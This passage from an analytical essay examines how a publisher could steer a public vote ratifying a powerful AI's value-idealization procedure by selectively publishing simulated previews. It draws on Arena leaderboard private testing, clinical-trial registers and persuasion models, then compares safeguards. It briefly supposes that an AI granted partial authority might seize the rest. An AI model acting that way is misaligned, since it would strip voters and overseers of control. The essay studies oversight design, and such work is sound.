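The court annulled a vote that had left the law unchanged, but let two stand after the law had changed. The errors in those votes also differed, so the cases don't prove that the change in law was decisive, but the court's stated reasons suggest that it mattered a great deal. In a ratification vote, it would be more important to be able to annul an approval than a rejection. Voters whom previews had misled into rejecting a procedure could vote again, provided the fallback hadn't removed the opportunity. But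 if previews had misled them into approving one, the AI might already be acting on its output, and undoing that could be much harder than repaying a year of pensions.

In both Swiss cases, the government itself disclosed the mistake. Officials may want to correct an honest error, but a publisher that deliberately selected its evidence has a strong incentive not to disclose that.

### The best of 27 models

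AI leaderboards show how results can be selected even when every published number is genuine. On Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena, users ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, ignoring ties. Developers can test unreleased models under code names and see the scores privately.

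In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. These counts are approximate, because the researchers collected contests from Arena and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Meta ran its tests shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta made one model public after the 27 private tests, and it ranked second. Under Arena's rules, Meta decided which of its scores the public would see.

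Meta had customised the second-placed version of Llama 4 to appeal to human voters, and it wasn't the version that people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review and added the downloadable version, which came 32nd according to Skila AI. Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports.

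### How much private testing adds

Every score depends partly on luck, because different users ask different questions. A developer who publishes only the highest of several scores is likely to publish one that luck has raised. Singh and colleagues tested this with two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the gap was within the margin of error. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can benefit from choosing the higher score even when the models are identical. The margins were about 20 points either way, so the standard error is about 10 points if they are the usual 95% margins. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

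Published estimates of the gain vary widely. Singh and colleagues give two different figures for their simulation, one in a summary of findings and one in the main text. Arena objects that both depend on how much variation the researchers assumed between models, and its own simulation produced a much smaller gain. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a separate estimate from 4,676 contests, using several evaluation setups. The last column of the table shows how often the published score would predict a win against an equally good model.

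| Estimate | Private variants | Extra points | Predicted wins against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | About 100 | 64% |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | About 50 | 57% |
| *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* | 27 | 32 to 56 | 55% to 58% |
| Arena | 50 | About 11 | 52% |

The estimates in the third row would probably be lower with more votes for each model. The gain from luck alone therefore seems to be well below 100 points, but a small gain can still change a ranking when many models have similar scores. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three pairs had a score gap large enough to pass a statistical test, even before any correction for hidden variants.

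The same paper explains why outsiders can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount. They don't know how many variants the developer tested or how similar those variants were. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so choosing the best of them raises the score less than choosing the best of several unrelated models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, for example, the gain from luck is half what it would be with independent errors.

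If the hidden runs were similar, a publisher would also have less to choose from than in the earlier example of ten independent runs. But the publisher could get more variety by changing the model or the instructions, as Cummins found with 252 combinations of settings.

### Finding a better model or a luckier score

Arena's best argument applies when a developer's variants differ in quality. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena says that the simulation by Singh and colleagues mixes real differences between models with luck, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and users benefit if the developer releases the better version.

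The same argument could justify some selection of previews. A publisher who simulates 27 versions of the Long Assembly and puts the most promising one on the ballot may have found a better procedure, though possibly one whose flaws are harder to see. A publisher who simulates a single version with 27 random seeds and publishes the most attractive future has found only a lucky run. Voters wouldn't get that future unless the AI had to follow the published run exactly. In the Llama 4 case, the publicly ranked version was different from the one people could download. A ratification vote would have the same problem if the publisher previewed one specification and the developers used another.

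Developers also learn what voters like from private testing. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data, then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure the gain in real votes. But it suggests that a publisher who tested previews on small groups could learn to make them more appealing without making them more accurate.

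### Voting again after release

Singh and colleagues called on Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Arena kept private testing, but since 18 September 2025 it has marked a score "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released model. Arena had originally proposed using such a label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel.

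The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, still let developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. But once Arena starts testing a publicly released model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

The two sides also disagree about whether Arena favoured large developers. Singh and colleagues say an unstated policy gave a few of them special access. Arena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer can test variants if there is enough capacity. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 Arena had reached $100 million in annualised revenue from selling evaluations to AI developers and other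 companies.

Collecting new votes is a good way to correct a score inflated by luck. If a model's first 3,000 votes put it 11 points too high, another 3,000 with equal weight would cut the excess roughly in half, and further votes would keep shrinking it. The public wouldn't need to know how many variants the developer had tested. New votes work as a correction here because people can keep comparing a model after its release and switch to another if it disappoints them. For a ratification vote, the new tests would have to be done beforehand.

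### Registering clinical trials

Singh and colleagues had to question unnamed models to find private tests. Medicine has tried to make hidden tests easier to count, because doctors rely on the results that companies and universities publish from their trials of treatments. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes a $2.5 million lawsuit that GlaxoSmithKline settled in 2004 after suppressing results showing that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children.

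Leading medical journals introduced their rule on advance registration in 2005. A 2007 US law also required sponsors to report the results of many trials on a public register, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains. Sponsors generally have a year after collecting the main data to report them. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, regulators had to adopt a further rule in 2016 before they could fine sponsors who failed to comply.

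Many sponsors still reported late or not at all. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law:

| Results on the register | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the one-year deadline | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not at all | 1,523 | 36.2% |

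The median time to report was 424 days, 59 days over the limit, and compliance had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues thought weak enforcement was the likely reason.

Results can also appear in journals, so a result missing from the register may still be public. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* counted results published in either place for 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had reported results for 58% of the trials within two years and 81% within five. But they had registered only 64% in advance, so a complete search of the register when each trial began would have missed more than a third of them.

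A reporting law may also leave out many of the trials people want to know about. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials with no results on the US register in October 2020. By the researchers' count, the US law covered only four of them, though a court ruling in February 2020 had extended the law to older trials. A national register of simulations could similarly miss those a publisher ran abroad.

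Registration clearly let outsiders see that results were missing, though none of these figures shows how much the rules increased reporting. DeVito and colleagues could count 1,523 unreported trials and publish each sponsor's record only because the register listed the trials. Voters in the earlier models could protect themselves if they knew that a publisher had run a simulation, and they could learn that from a register.

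That protection is weaker when many publishers are late for innocent reasons. Suppose half of all registered simulations have favourable results, half the publishers miss the deadline whatever they find, and the rest hide only unfavourable results. One in three missing results would then be favourable, so voters couldn't tell whether a publisher was disorganised or hiding an unfavourable result.

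Disorganisation may explain many of the missing medical results. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of complying were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government. The odds were about 12 times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. A commercial publisher of previews might therefore be good at meeting deadlines, even though it had more to gain from hiding a bad run.

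Late results can still help doctors who will go on prescribing a drug for years, but when a vote has a fixed date, a result that arrives 59 days late is no more useful to voters than one that was never reported.

### When nobody can check afterwards

In each case, people had some way to check the information later. Swiss officials could recount the couples, Arena's users could vote on the released model, and doctors could observe more patients. These checks sometimes came too late to prevent harm. Patients were already taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx when evidence of its heart risks led the company to withdraw it.

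After voters approve a value-idealization procedure, they can compare its preview with what the AI does, but by then it may be too late to reverse the decision. They may also disagree about whether an unexpected result is a mistake or something they would have wanted on reflection.

If voters reject the procedure, nobody will find out what it would have produced, so the preview can't be compared with real results. An opponent who published only the procedure's most alarming runs might never face a correction.

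## Which safeguards would limit the steering?

A ratification vote would be hard to correct afterwards, so safeguards against selective previews have to work before anyone votes. Each safeguard should be judged by which of the publisher's choices it removes, because a publisher who loses one choice can often use another to get the same result.

### Registering every run

The simplest rule would require the publisher to register each simulation before starting it and to publish every result. A publisher who followed it could no longer run the Long Assembly ten times and show only the best future.

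Medical registers show that many sponsors miss their deadlines for publishing results. The organisers of a ratification vote could avoid this problem by not holding the vote until every registered result is public. That condition should cover only results registered by the procedure's sponsor, since an opponent could otherwise block the vote by registering a simulation and never finishing it.

A register lists only the runs that someone reports. Auditors could look for unreported runs by checking how much computing power the publisher had used, and by Gao's reasoning the check needn't be exact. In the earlier example, a bad procedure needed four times as many runs to imitate a good one, so auditors who could rule out a fourfold discrepancy would prevent that imitation. But they would probably miss rehearsals with a small model, which need little computing power, and the publisher could still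 use those to choose which settings to register.

Registration also leaves the publisher free to design each run, so the publisher could still register a 20-year preview and report it faithfully. Dai and colleagues found that a publisher can benefit even when everyone knows how many runs it can make. Someone else would therefore have to decide what every preview must cover at a minimum, such as a set number of years, how the worst-off tenth fare and what would happen if voters said no.

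With a register, each preview could also carry a label such as "one of ten runs". A similar hint helped many people in Enke's experiment, so the label would be worth including even if some voters ignored it.

### Drawing runs by lot

Voters can't read hundreds of simulated futures, but organisers could draw a few at random from the register for them to read. In the earlier example, a good procedure gives an acceptable output in 80% of runs, a bad one does so in 20%, and voters think there is a 30% chance that the procedure is good. A voter with a threshold of 0.5 who sees five random runs should approve if at least three are acceptable. She then approves about 32% of the time, and one in eight of her approvals goes to a bad procedure, compared with about two in three when she mistook the best of ten runs for a single run.

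The lottery should also pick the random seeds, and only after the publisher has registered its code. Otherwise the publisher could try thousands of seeds in private and register the most flattering ones.

A small random sample of lives will usually miss rare disasters. If 1% of simulated people lead terrible lives, five randomly chosen life stories will include none of them 95% of the time. Voters would need to read about 300 stories for a 95% chance of seeing at least one terrible life. A good preview would therefore combine random lives with a deliberate search for the worst ones, and somebody would have to direct that search.

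### Proving that a run took place

Cryptography could let outsiders check a simulation without trusting the publisher. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it, and checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation. Such proofs exist for language models, but they are still slow. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and about two seconds to check the proof. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the model into parts and keeps the proof for each part below 4 kilobytes. But the proving time for attention, the part of a model that relates words to each other, grows with the model's size. The reported tests used very small models.

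If each of the Long Assembly's 10,000 simulated people required just one run of Llama-2-7B a day for ten years, the assembly would need 36.5 million runs. Proving them all with zkLLM would take one machine about 450 years, or a thousand machines between five and six months. A real debate would need many more runs and probably a much larger model.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a faster method. The publisher takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals the values along a path through the model for someone to check. At that speed, committing to all 36.5 million runs would take about two and a half days. The proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes each, and each covers only part of a calculation.

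Spot checks can catch widespread forgery. If the publisher had altered 10% of the runs and a check always exposed an altered one, checking 20 at random would catch the publisher 88% of the time. But spot checks would almost certainly miss a single altered run among millions, and Shimao and Khern-am-nuai found that a tiny change can sometimes reverse a simulated debate.

Other proofs cover how a developer trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to certify the outcome of training. In tests with artificial data, the proof took under a minute to generate and less than half a second to check. Such a proof might help show where a simulation's model came from, but not how the publisher used it.

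Faster proofs would not solve the main problem, which is that a selective preview can consist entirely of genuine runs. A proof can show that a published run is genuine, but not that the publisher made no other runs.

### Letting voters choose the questions

A publisher who has to answer other people's questions can no longer decide what the previews cover. For instance, somebody can defeat the 20-year preview just by asking what happens after year 20.

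A citizens' panel modeled on Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review could choose the questions. In Oregon, a small group of randomly selected voters spends several days questioning campaigners and experts about a ballot measure, then writes a statement for the official voters' pamphlet. A panel on the Long Assembly could ask about the lives of the worst-off or request a forecast of what would happen after a no vote.

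A small panel would overlook some concerns. If 5% of the population has a certain worry, a random panel of 24 has a 71% chance of including at least one person who shares it. If only 1% has it, the chance is 21%. The panel could reduce this problem by inviting questions from the public.

Honest answers would be harder to guarantee than in Oregon, where campaigners and experts can use public records and experience from other states. Every answer about the Long Assembly would come from a simulation, so the panel would need its own access to that simulation, or at least a record of the runs behind each answer.

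The publisher shouldn't choose the panel or its experts either. Alonso and Câmara consider a politician who can privately show an endorser the truth before the endorser advises voters. If she can choose the endorser from a wide range of people whose views are publicly known, she does as well as if she designed the evidence herself. Her best choice is someone more biased towards the proposal than the voters are, but less biased than she is. A moderately sympathetic auditor could therefore be as useful to a publisher as control of the previews.

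### Showing everyone the same preview

Requiring everyone to see the same preview would stop the publisher from coordinating different messages, which it did in the examples with nine and seven voters.

Voters might still want personal answers, such as what would happen to their religion or their town. An open archive could provide these by letting anyone ask a question and everyone read the answer. Campaigners could still send different extracts to different groups, but opponents could find the answers left out.

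This rule doesn't stop a publisher from assembling a majority with one public message, as in the example with three voters and three plans.

### Rival publishers

An opponent could publish what the sponsor leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study rivals who try to influence a decision-maker with evidence she can check. If she is sophisticated and well informed, one source may be enough, because she can infer what it is hiding. If she isn't, competition alone generally doesn't guarantee that she learns everything. But she needs less knowledge and scepticism when the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side will want to reveal whatever the other hides. Voters who forgot to ask about nine hidden runs would still learn the results if an opponent had them and published them.

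Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, find a similar effect when rivals design the evidence. They add a defence lawyer to the example of the prosecutor and the judge. If only the defence lawyer could investigate, he would gather no evidence, and the judge would acquit everyone. If only the prosecutor could investigate, he could get 60% of defendants convicted. When both can investigate, the only equilibrium is full disclosure, and the judge convicts only the 30% who are guilty. This is because neither side can take back what the other has revealed, and if the judge were left in doubt, one of them would gain by revealing more.

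*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) points to a reason why neither side can do better than it would under full disclosure. Either side can reveal the whole truth, so each can secure at least the result that full disclosure would give it. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than that without leaving the other with less than it can secure.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's analysis also covers several receivers who see the same evidence. In the example with three plans, an opponent would name the plan the procedure had produced, and the two losers would vote it down, reducing the sponsor's chance of winning from 100% to 0%.

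In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) tested a milder kind of competition with 173 people. Senders saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing. Receivers tried to guess the number, and senders earned more if the guess was high. In one version, two senders each had their own number and also competed to be the one the receiver preferred.

| Sender's number | Revealed it with no rival | Revealed it with a rival |
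|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Receivers earned more when senders competed because the receivers saw more of the numbers, not because they became noticeably better at guessing the hidden ones. Competition can therefore help people who never learn to be suspicious when a sender withholds a number. Most senders with a 1 or a 2 still hid it, however, and neither sender could reveal the other's number, whereas a real opponent might.

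### When competition fails

Full disclosure in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model depends on the strong assumptions that evidence costs nothing, every publisher can produce any evidence it likes, and the receiver absorbs all of it without effort.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two drug companies that can each reveal how well their drug works or reveal nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given customer. Half the customers always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50%. The table shows each company's share of all customers.

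| | Company A's share | Company B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals | 25% | 25% |
| Only A reveals | 20% | 40% |
| Both reveal | 34% | 34% |

When the two companies can each test only their own drug, both stay silent, although both would sell more if both revealed their results. If they could test each other's drugs, each would want to publish the results for its rival's drug, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Two developers on the same ballot could likewise both stay silent, to their own disadvantage, if each could simulate only its own procedure. They should therefore have to release specifications complete enough for rivals to simulate their procedures.

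Having more competing publishers may also help. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies senders who each disclose the quality of their own proposal. Each reveals more as the number of senders grows, approaching full disclosure in the limit. But very few organisations could afford to simulate something like the Long Assembly, so a ratification vote might have only two or three publishers.

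Unequal computing power is another problem. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed to leave people at least as informed as collusion would only if any one sender can raise the level of information as far as all of them could together. An opponent who can't afford enough computing power can't do that. Of 100 plans in the earlier example, the sponsor's 20-year preview wins approval for 30 acceptable plans and 30 that go wrong later. If an opponent can afford to simulate 50 years and exposes 20 of the 30 bad plans, voters still approve 40 plans, including 10 bad ones. Public funding for the opponent's simulations could expose more of the bad plans.

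Rivals may also share an interest in hiding something. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two firms whose products might both be good, both be bad, or differ, with only the second being good. Under competition, consumers always learn whether the products differ in quality, but they may not learn whether both are good or both are bad. The sponsors of procedures X and Y might similarly reveal which procedure was better but not whether either was better than the status quo. The contest therefore needs at least one well-funded publisher who wants voters to reject both.

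Even direct opponents can want to hide the same information. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer disagree about the verdict, but both want to stop terrorists from learning whether the CIA used torture. If they care about this enough, neither reveals anything. Rival developers might likewise withhold details that could help someone misuse an AI, perhaps for good reasons, but voters would still know less as a result.

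Voters with limited time may not read both sides, and a publisher could hide an awkward result among thousands of harmless ones. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) offers some reassurance, because in its model two competing senders are enough to make the evidence the receiver sees fully informative, even though it comes from only one of them.

Timing can also weaken competition. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when senders take turns, each may keep quiet for fear of what the other would reveal in reply. They also describe two news organisations that rush out poor reports to avoid looking slow. Organisers of a ratification vote could make such rushing less likely by setting a common release date, though some reasons for careless work would remain. They could also leave several weeks for replies.

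### Requiring more than a majority

A stricter voting rule forces the publisher to persuade more cautious voters, who need better evidence. The table uses the same three voters as before, with a shared prior of 0.3 and thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The last three columns show each voter's average payoff under the publisher's best policy.

| Yes votes needed | Chance of approval | Mistaken approvals | Voter at 0.4 | Voter at 0.5 | Voter at 0.9 |
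|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 0 | −0.15 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | +0.10 | 0 | −2.40 |
| 3 | 33% | 10% | +0.28 | +0.27 | 0 |

All three voters do best under unanimity, including the two who could have won without the third. The publisher still gets every acceptable output approved, but can no longer get most of the unacceptable ones approved.

Alonso and Câmara prove that a unanimity rule is at least as good for every voter as any other rule when voters rank the possible outputs in the same order and would all vote the same way if they knew the truth. If voters agree on the ranking but not on which outputs are good enough to accept, a majority of them does at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority. This second result holds when a majority would reject the procedure without a preview. Some voters can be worse off under a supermajority rule, because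 they would have accepted a mediocre output that more cautious voters rejected.

A two-thirds requirement is more reliable than a promise by voters to reject any procedure without full disclosure, because a majority would find that promise as hard to keep as a single voter would. Alonso and Câmara add that the minority would struggle to prove in court that the evidence wasn't informative enough. Checking whether a procedure has won two-thirds of the vote is much easier.

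The drawback of a stricter rule is that it gives opponents more power. In a large electorate whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a preview that raises everyone's belief to 75% wins 75% of the vote. The table compares a sponsor who faces a prior of 0.3 with an opponent who faces a prior of 0.8. In each case, only one of them publishes.

| Yes votes required | Approval, sponsor publishing | Mistaken approvals | Rejection, opponent publishing | Acceptable outputs rejected |
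|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 60% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Two-thirds | 45% | 33% | 60% | 50% |
| Three-quarters | 40% | 25% | 80% | 75% |

With a three-quarters rule, the opponent can block three out of four acceptable outputs that voters would have approved without a preview. A supermajority is therefore safest when both sides can publish, or when wrongly rejecting a procedure does little harm. Yudkowsky's design for CEV similarly requires more agreement to steer humanity towards a specific future than to rule one out.

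A stricter rule can also require more certainty than any evidence could provide. If the best simulation could raise voters' belief to only 70%, a three-quarters rule would reject every procedure in this example, good or bad. Alonso and Câmara accept that when voters already lean towards yes, most of them may prefer a simple-majority rule for this kind of reason.

Requiring a supermajority would limit the steering less than replacing private previews with a single public one. In the model of a large electorate with a prior of 0.3 and thresholds of 0.5, moving from a simple majority to a two-thirds rule lowers the publisher's best chance of winning with private previews from about 90% to 75%. A single public preview would limit it to 60% under either rule.

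### Graded ballots

A graded ballot would ask voters how much authority the AI should have, from none to full, which would remove the sharp threshold of a yes-or-no vote. Suppose the AI's share of authority equalled voters' average belief that the output was acceptable. With a prior of 0.3, the AI would get 30% of full authority on average whatever the publisher showed, because the average posterior always equals the prior. The publisher would then gain nothing by selecting evidence, but would also have no reason to publish any.

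Voters would have reasons to exaggerate, though. Someone who thought the right level was 20% might answer zero to pull the average down. Using the median instead removes this incentive, provided that each voter has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. People who want all or nothing would still make the ballot work much like a yes-or-no vote. It is also unclear what 30% of full authority would mean, since an AI with that much might be able to take the rest.

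A ballot with only three options has mixed effects. In the earlier examples, adding a limited trial could force the publisher to provide stronger evidence, but a sender who already knew the output could still gain by making vague but true statements.

### Limiting what the publisher learns

A publisher can't base its previews on results that it doesn't have. Ichihashi (2019), in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, asks when it helps a receiver to restrict what the sender can find out. His example fits a publisher who shares some of the voter's interests. Three outputs are equally likely:

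| | Good output | Output that favours the publisher | Broken output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter's payoff from approval | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Publisher's payoff from approval | +1 | +1 | −1 |

If the publisher can learn everything about the output, it gives a favourable preview to both the good output and the self-serving one, and the voter gains nothing on average. If it can learn only whether the output is good, it can't tell the self-serving output from the broken one. Those two are worth zero to the publisher on average, so it has no reason to give them a favourable preview. It can then report honestly, and the voter gains 1/3 on average.

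The restriction doesn't help a lone voter if the publisher wants a yes whatever the output. Ichihashi proves that such a publisher always leaves her as well off as she would be with no preview. A developer who only wanted permission to launch would fit this case, while one who also had to live under the AI might be closer to the first case.

Under majority rule, a publisher's ignorance can protect voters even if the publisher always wants a yes. In the example with three plans, a publisher who didn't know which plan the procedure would produce couldn't truthfully rule any of them out, so the vote would fail and voters would average 0 instead of −0.3.

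A more practical version would have an independent institute run the simulations and release the results to the publisher and the public at the same time. The publisher could still influence the design, but it couldn't hide a result it disliked. The institute would then have the same power to select, so it would need the same register.

### Having no previews

Bostrom worried that previews could destroy a compromise, because opposed groups might each accept CEV only while they expected it to take their side. Suppose the winner in the three-plan example gains 3 and each loser still loses 1. Before anyone knows which plan will result, each voter expects (3 − 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33, and all three vote yes. Under full disclosure, an honest preview reveals the plan and the two losers vote no. The procedure therefore fails every time, even though all three voters would have gained on average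 by approving it blind. A rival publisher would do the same damage, since an opponent would want to reveal the plan.

One reply is that this loss is tiny compared with the benefit of catching a catastrophe. If the procedure could also go wrong in a way that made each voter lose 100, voting blind would be worthwhile only if the chance of this were below 1 in 301. Few people would be that confident about an untested procedure for governing a powerful AI.

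The same reply suggests that deliberate randomness could restore some of the lost ignorance. Organisers could preview three versions of a procedure, each favouring a different group, and hold the vote before a lottery chose between them. Voters would know every possible result but not whether their own group would be favoured. They could reject the whole set if one version was catastrophic, and otherwise each would again expect +0.33. But the lottery might replace the plan people would want after reflection with one they would not, which defeats some of the purpose of idealizing values. The losers might also refuse to accept the draw.

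Another compromise is a preview that shows only whether the output is catastrophic, much like the verdict of Yudkowsky's Last Judge. The groups would not learn which of them had won. But they would have to trust whoever decided what counted as a catastrophe, which a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist might define differently.

A complete ban on publishing previews would protect voters from some kinds of steering, including the kind in the original three-plan example. But developers could still simulate the procedure in secret. They would then know what voters were approving, while voters had only a description that almost any version could fit. A leak shortly before the vote would also have more influence, because voters would have no other previews to compare it with.

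### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What the publisher loses | What the publisher keeps | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and publish every run | Hiding bad results | The design of each run | Delays, and cheap rehearsals may go unnoticed |
| Draw runs and seeds by lot | Choosing a lucky run | The model and settings | Misses rare disasters |
| Prove or audit each run | Faking a result | Selection among genuine runs | Very slow for large simulations, unless checks are partial |
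| Let a citizens' panel choose the questions | Control over what previews cover | Control of the simulation that answers them | A small panel may overlook some concerns |
| Show everyone the same preview | Coordinating private messages | Building a majority with one message | Fewer personal answers, unless there is an open archive |
| Fund an opposing publisher | Hiding facts the opponent can find | Facts that both sides want hidden | Expensive, and may break useful compromises |
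| Require a supermajority | Winning with weak evidence | Persuading just enough voters | Opponents can block more good procedures |
| Use a graded ballot | Exploiting a single threshold | Some influence if there are few grades | Voters may exaggerate, and partial authority may not be safe |
| Limit what the publisher learns | Basing previews on the full results | The design of the previews | Doesn't help a single voter if the publisher always wants a yes |
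| Preview only catastrophes | Selecting other details | Influence over what counts as a catastrophe | Voters learn little else |
| Ban previews | Publishing selected evidence | Secret simulations and the procedure's description | Voters can't see a catastrophe coming |
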